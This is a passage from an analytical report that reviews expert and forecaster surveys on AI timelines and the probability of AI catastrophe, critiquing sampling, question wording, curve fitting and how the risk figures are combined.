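| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The people at the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but 42 per cent of those who replied, and they gave the highest estimate of catastrophe. They also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. If each group counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the average would be

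$$\frac{88 \times 18 + 111 \times 24 + 250 \times 6 + 100 \times 8}{549} \approx 12 \text{ per cent}$$

instead of 18. Even this assumes that the people in each group who ignored the email would have answered like those who replied, which is a lot to assume of the Greek association, where nine in ten ignored it.

### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys with nearly the same questions. It invites everyone who has recently published in certain leading AI conferences and journals, so its sample depends much less on who knows the organisers. It recruited from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues in 2023 and 2024.

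| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. The organisers later cleaned the data again, and it moved by a year.)

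AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest survey results. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The answers therefore don't reflect how researchers reacted to the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts had hardly changed before then. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2060.

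Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the general forecast, which jumped 13 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers might have had good reason to revise the general forecast more, because the list leaves out much of what people do. But ChatGPT may have changed their impression of the field more than their view of any specific problem.

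The forecasts are inconsistent in other ways too. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, so it cannot arrive before machines can do the hardest one. Yet the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years, and a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Still, the inconsistency suggests that the dates are accurate to within some years at best, even as a record of what researchers believe.

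A newer but much weaker poll suggests that some researchers now expect faster progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers, online in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI, and little can be concluded from only 103 responses.

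### Every task or every occupation

The strangest result in the table is the gap between its last two columns. In 2024 the date for full automation of labour was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was larger in the earlier surveys and exceeded a century in 2022.

The two events are defined in almost the same way, except that HLMI concerns every *task* and full automation every *occupation*. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks. If machines could do all of those tasks better than the surgeon, it is hard to see why it would take another half-century before they could do the job. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

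Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Others may have allowed for a war or some other disaster.
- People asked about full automation first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.
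- Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction.

Each of these would imply something different. If physical work explains the gap, researchers expect machines to take over thinking long before they take over plumbing, and the earlier date is the relevant one for a transformation driven by research. If respondents slipped into forecasting adoption, the later date is partly a forecast about society, on which AI researchers have no special expertise. The surveys cannot separate these explanations. (The occupations that respondents most often named as the last to go were in computing and mathematics, close to their own.)

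"AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" and "AI researchers don't expect AI to be able to do every job until nearly 2100" are both fair reports of the same survey. If a policy argument quotes only one, the timeline it gives depends on which survey question it comes from.

### Naming a year or a probability

The organisers also varied how they asked for forecasts. They gave half the respondents three probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within each.

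In 2023, respondents asked to name years gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, by 2040. Answers from those asked to name probabilities implied 34 years, or 2057. The same difference had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Because the organisers assigned people to the two versions at random, the wording must have caused most of it. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two sets of answers 17 years apart. There is stronger evidence that forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023, since even the longer 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

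Müller and Bostrom asked all respondents to name years, and used an easier definition of HLMI than the AI Impacts survey did a few years later. Their date of 2040 therefore can't be compared directly with that survey's 2061, and the later date does not show that researchers had become more sceptical.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points, and the analysts need a probability for every year. They assume that each person's beliefs follow a *gamma distribution*, a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to HLMI within $t$ years, then

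$$F_i(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)}\int_0^{t/\theta_i}u^{k_i-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $k_i$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta_i$ stretches it in time, and $\Gamma(k_i)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 per cent. For each person the analysts choose the $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. They then average the curves of all $n$ respondents,

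$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

and look for the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so 2047 becomes the published date, although two of the three put the chance far from 50 per cent. The early dates need even more care. The 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, a figure that would also result if one researcher in ten were certain of it and the other nine thought it impossible.

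The shape of the curve also affects the results. It has two adjustable numbers but must fit three answers, so it will usually miss at least one slightly. It always climbs to 100 per cent eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI might never be possible. For respondents who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, everything after the fiftieth year comes from the formula. The full-automation date in the 2023 survey was 93 years away, so for many respondents it depends heavily on an assumption about years they weren't asked about.

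Adamczewski revisited these choices using the 2023 data. He treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking about one event, and gave two dates instead of one. On his analysis, researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The same survey can also be summarised as "even odds by 2047", which would seem much more urgent to a minister.

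His summary usefully shows how unsure the researchers are. Pooling the two questions makes sense if the answers differ only because of the wording, since pooling then removes that effect. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled forecast describes neither. AI Impacts published its own reanalysis in December 2024 and released the code, so outsiders can try other curves and averages.

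### What researchers expect HLMI to do

The case for separate rules concerns the effects of HLMI, and the closest survey question is about what would follow it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 saw a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within 30 years.

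"Dramatically" is not defined here, so it is unclear whether respondents meant something on the scale of the industrial revolution. But most of them clearly expected HLMI to matter more than an ordinary new product. They also didn't expect its full effects to be immediate. Asked in the same survey about the argument for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems, half gave it no more than a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct. A gap of some years between HLMI and its largest effects would give governments time to respond, if they noticed that HLMI had arrived.

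### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts has asked only some of its respondents how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has drawn the most attention from newspapers. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for 2024.

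The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or 10 per cent, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

In 2023 the organisers gave other respondents slightly different wording. When the question added a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4 per cent. When it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 19.4 per cent. These figures should not be higher than those for the question that named no cause, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could bring about extinction or disempowerment. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, and if a few extra words can shift the answers by a few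 points, a difference of that size between two surveys means little.

Researchers' answers vary far more from person to person than between versions of the question. In 2023, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The paper also reports that language models given the same question nearly all answered between about 4 and 16 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence, for the same reason that agreement among a panel of simulated experts is.

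Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024, a quarter of researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and that outsiders therefore have no consensus to trust. That is a fair description of the numbers, but a government may not need a consensus. When all three versions of the question are combined, 51 per cent of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, which is much larger than the risks people normally accept from a new technology.

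Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 turned the earlier result into "a 5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines were wrong in two ways. The question also covered a permanent loss of human control over the future, which people might survive, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between that and extinction. Researchers also did not agree on 5 percent, which was the middle answer in a very wide range.

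Many of the same researchers are both hopeful and worried about superhuman AI. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from it were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

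Surveys of similar people produced different answers to an older version of the outcome question. Respondents in 2016 gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, such as human extinction. Researchers in the 2019 survey gave it 2 per cent.

### Who answers, and who does not

For the 2024 survey, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. Removing people they had invited by mistake left 1,580. About nine in ten of the people they emailed did not take part, so how well the results represent the whole group depends on whether those people hold similar views to the ones who did.

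Some arithmetic shows how much. Let $x$ be the percentage of non-respondents who would put extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. With a response rate of 10 per cent, the share of everyone invited who hold that view is

$$0.1 \times 51 + 0.9x$$

If no non-respondents shared the concern, the true figure would be about 5 per cent. If all of them did, it would be about 95 per cent. Neither extreme is believable. But if people who worry about AI are keener to answer, and only a quarter of non-respondents share the concern, the true figure would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. That would still be thousands of researchers, but less than half the field.

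The organisers have checked for this problem by comparing the groups they invited in 2023. Most responded at similar rates, and the move from two venues to six had no notable effect on opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness, partly because the organisers described their methods too briefly in 2022. The checks are reassuring about traits that can be looked up, such as where a person works or studied, but like the weighting in LEAP, they can't show whether worried people are more likely to reply.

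Self-selection can have large effects. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees nearly the same question. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other reasons for the difference, including a small change of wording, a choice of ranges instead of an exact number, and two years of progress in AI. Still, people who choose to attend an event about a danger are unlikely to be typical. AI Impacts avoids the worst of this bias by inviting everyone named on a list of publications.

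Relying on that list probably leaves the survey with too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work at conferences, as Portfolio reports from the 2024 study. These staff see new systems months before anyone else. It is hard to say which way their absence skews the results, because they may know more about what is coming but also have money and reputations at stake.

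SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a video series in which Palisade Research, a non-profit group, interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common such people are in their companies.

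### What worries researchers most

Another study appears to contradict all of this. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio.

The two results are compatible. AI Impacts asks respondents how probable an outcome is, while the open question records the one main concern that comes to mind first. A researcher might see a 10 per cent chance of extinction some decades away and regard false information as certain and already here. She would then be among the 51 per cent in one study and the 97 per cent in the other. If both samples represented the same population, at least 48 per cent of it would belong to both groups.

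Answers within the AI Impacts survey support this reading. In 2024 respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years:

| Scenario | Share who saw cause for substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% |
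| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

The researchers' top concerns are mostly about misuse, with some about structural harm, and misalignment ranks well below them. Researchers who give a sizeable probability to catastrophe are still more widely worried about harms that governments already have some tools to address. This does not make the extreme scenario less probable, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that AI researchers want politicians to deal with extinction first.

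The researchers surveyed don't agree on a single policy either. In 2024, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. For the next five years, 34 per cent preferred faster global progress in AI, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower progress. The share who wanted *much* slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since the previous survey.

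## What forecasting panels and risk specialists have found

The AI Impacts surveys collect a few answers from each of many researchers. Other projects have questioned smaller groups more closely, by having them debate one another, by surveying the same people month after month, or by asking specialists only about the dangers they know best. These groups' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by about 2030 range from less than one in a thousand to more than one in five. Much of that range comes from differences in what counted as a catastrophe and what respondents had to assume.

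### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They answered dozens of shorter-range questions as well as the long-range ones, so in the coming decades the organisers can check whether people who were right about 2024 or 2030 were also right about 2050.

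Saeri and colleagues cite the experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as about 3 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high, according to a reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Saeri and colleagues also report probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that killed at least a tenth of humanity.

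Part of the gap may reflect a general difference in outlook rather than views about AI, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and just over half dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, but this is a guess.

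The two groups' records so far do not show which to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

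In a side experiment, the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 depended heavily on the format of the question. When the organisers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked for a "1 in" number and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible than the public, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ only by a factor of eight, so even a tiny fraction of the effect on the public could matter.

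Few participants changed their minds, perhaps partly because they argued mostly through written comments. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. Their failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the disagreement can't be resolved.

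### What the standing panel expects

LEAP, the monthly panel that the same institute began in 2025, has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer alongside them.

In one of the early surveys, panellists compared AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of past technologies. The median expert expected a "technology of the century", like electricity or the car. On average, the experts gave a 32 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave a 22 per cent chance. The experts gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be no more important than a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder.

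The 32 per cent figure is unusually relevant to transformative AI because it is one of the few expert estimates of AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities. It is probably a little too high for Karnofsky's definition, because the category includes the printing press as well as the Industrial Revolution. The median expectation falls short of his definition, since Muehlhauser did not count electricity as transformative. A typical panellist therefore expects AI to be very important but not transformative by 2040, while seeing a sizeable chance that it will be transformative.

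Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's forecasts for 2030 were less dramatic. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American work hours, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, and to provide daily companionship or emotional support to 15 per cent of adults. White-collar employment was expected to grow by 2 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent on the existing trend. Dario Amodei had warned in May 2025 that overall unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The panel, then, expected AI to slow office hiring but not to cause the mass job loss that would leave a government without its tax base.

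Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them saw a more than 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance below 30 per cent. On questions where experts could express uncertainty, about half the total variation came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own doubt, so knowing which expert to trust would still leave a good deal of uncertainty.

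The experts' professions explained almost none of their disagreement. When the researchers compared pairs of expert groups on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are more skeptical of AI progress than people in the industry.

The panel returned to the question of AGI in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it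 at 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. Suppose that one expert holds both median views. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

or 40 per cent, so she would not reach even odds until some years after 2050. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would make her sound more confident than she is.

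### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70 per cent and the public's was 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The threshold for deaths is close to the one in the American state laws, although those laws cover only certain causes.

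For larger disasters, the organisers asked panellists to assume a particular speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive died within five years:

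| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk of mass death by five for the two later dates, but it has a much smaller effect on cybercrime. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, an increase of 52 per cent. If these experts are right, very fast progress would make this ordinary kind of misuse somewhat worse and mass death several times more likely. That supports treating the extreme scenario as more than a larger version of present problems. But the comparison depends on how people imagine the two futures, and someone who already fears AI may imagine the rapid one as particularly dangerous.

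Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it would give policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Some of the spread in their probabilities therefore comes from the dispute over correcting harm after it happens, which also divides advocates of a separate framework from their critics.

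The panel also estimated the risk of a structural harm. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay roughly the same. Some panellists thought rapid progress would strengthen tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

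Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not fulfil the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, though it would have if the question had covered "government restrictions on AI" in general.

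### The dispute over the scenario question

Combining the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into a single overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. Murphy and colleagues seemed to have supplied these probabilities in November 2025, when they reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress, with "moderate" progress as the middle scenario.

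The survey had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for progress by then. Critics pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote and be 90 per cent sure that she will win.

Two experts could reasonably give the same answer of 23 per cent while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23 per cent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to.

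A member of the research team defended the question, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's later judgement lets the organisers reward accurate answers even though nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. If panellists thought nearly everyone would agree in 2030, their predicted shares would be close to probabilities. But the survey did not ask how much agreement they expected, so readers cannot tell how close the two are.

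The critics also objected that the original report had left out the words "best match". Panellists had only three choices, so someone who expected hardly any progress would still have had to choose "slow". That scenario was fairly ambitious, with AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a working day, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was too much progress for the lowest option. The researcher replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

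By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that reality most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The correction does not change the panel's other forecasts, including those that assume slow or rapid progress. But it means that these shares cannot be used as weights to average the 2 and 10 per cent risks of catastrophe by 2100.

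### The MIT Delphi study

A core team of five researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study by Saeri and colleagues to find out which dangers from AI deserve attention first. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, most of whom specialised in AI's risks. In September 2025 each expert judged how much harm various risks would do over the next five years. The experts then received feedback and could revise their judgements in further rounds in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

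The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI's risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

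Without new measures, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe by September 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives some of the highest figures and shows how much the experts thought practical measures would help.

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
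| Use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical measures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last three are structural harms. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons does not change how its owner's profits are distributed. Saeri and colleagues conclude that these problems are matters for competition policy, labour protections and governance. Advocates of separate rules for transformative AI have argued something similar. However, the study did not describe the practical measures in detail, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

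The experts gave strikingly high probabilities of catastrophe within five years, but there are several reasons to treat their estimates with caution. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and other participants volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and may worry most about their own speciality. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. The researchers did not choose the experts for their skill at forecasting.

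LEAP's panel gives a rough check. Experts there put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62 per cent by 2050. If such an event happened, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Someone holding both views would put the chance by 2031 at

$$0.62 \times 0.25 \approx 0.16.$$

That 16 per cent covers every cause and counts an accident with 50 deaths, yet it is lower than the MIT panel's figure for each of its three highest risks. The MIT definition also includes intangible harm, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from who answered and how the researchers averaged the results.

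### Why the risks cannot be added

Eighteen risks of 10 per cent each add up to 180 per cent, which is impossible as a probability. For two events, $A$ and $B$, the chance that at least one happens is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

The last term subtracts the cases that the first two count twice. The MIT study could include many such cases. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed two million people, the event would count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Depending on the overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe from these two categories could be from 21.5 to 42.5 per cent.

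With 18 risks the possible range is enormous. If all of them described the same disaster, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10 per cent. If they were independent, it would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85,$$

or 85 per cent, and with the least possible overlap it could reach 100 per cent. The study did not ask about combinations, so nothing in it can narrow the range. Some of the categories also cause others. A race between developers is harmful mostly because it makes accidents, weapons or misaligned systems more likely. GlobeNewswire (2026), carrying the announcement of the study, reports the researchers' own warning against combining the figures into one.

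### Safety leaders and Nordic experts

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Half the answers fell between 14 and 50 per cent, and all of them fell between 5 and 95 per cent.

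Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers had given a median of 10 per cent to a similar question in late 2024. Their question asked about AI and had no deadline, while the summit's covered any cause before 2100. The most important difference is who answered, because people rarely become leaders in preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely. One reader of the published results complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly for their views, show them essays by influential members of the same circle, and then report that leaders agree.

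"Disempowerment" also meant different things to different respondents. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad in itself. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The safety leaders' median of 25 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

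These leaders also expected AGI early. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of it was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. This definition is close to the AI Impacts question about full automation of labour, for which researchers gave 2098. The AGI definition leaves out up to a tenth of jobs, and the surveys were 14 months apart. These differences may explain part of the 65-year gap, but hardly all of it.

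The summit's respondents were the group most worried about extinction, but when the organisers asked where more effort should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents wanted slightly less work on takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question about the period up to 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

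Most surveys have no good way to record that last answer. A respondent who has to enter a number may type 5 or 10 per cent to mean "I don't know", and the analyst will treat it as a considered judgement. If she leaves the question blank, the median excludes her. Refusing to give a number does not mean the risk is zero, and a government still has to decide what to do. But the share of experts who think no estimate is possible is worth publishing beside the estimates.

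### Dates from Metaculus and a comparison

Forecasters on the open platform Metaculus give earlier dates for AGI than LEAP's experts do. In late July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Both questions depend on a system passing particular tests, which are harder for the second question. Neither requires AI to outperform leading professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the Metaculus dates are compatible with LEAP's 2050.

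The table sets these estimates side by side. Probabilities are medians, except for the MIT study's means and the tournament's range for 2030.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | Tournament superforecasters |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Tournament experts |
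| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% | LEAP experts by 2030, roughly, since LEAP assumed a speed of progress |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | 0.08%; 2% | LEAP experts assuming rapid progress |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | 1%; 10% | LEAP experts assuming slow progress |
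| LEAP experts and superforecasters, 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% and 70% | Each other |
| MIT Delphi experts, 2025 | A named risk causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Other risks in the same study, without adding them |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | Safety leaders, roughly |
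| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | AI Impacts researchers, roughly |
| Nordic experts | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some gave none | None, without a median |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Assumed before 2100 | 2050 and 2047 | Each other |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | None | 2033 | AI Impacts researchers on full automation, roughly |
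| AI Impacts researchers, 2024 | AI could do every job | None | 2098 | Safety leaders on AGI, roughly |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | AI passes the site's easier or harder set of tests | None | August 2028 and October 2032 | Earlier Metaculus forecasts on the same question |

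## How much weight the estimates can bear

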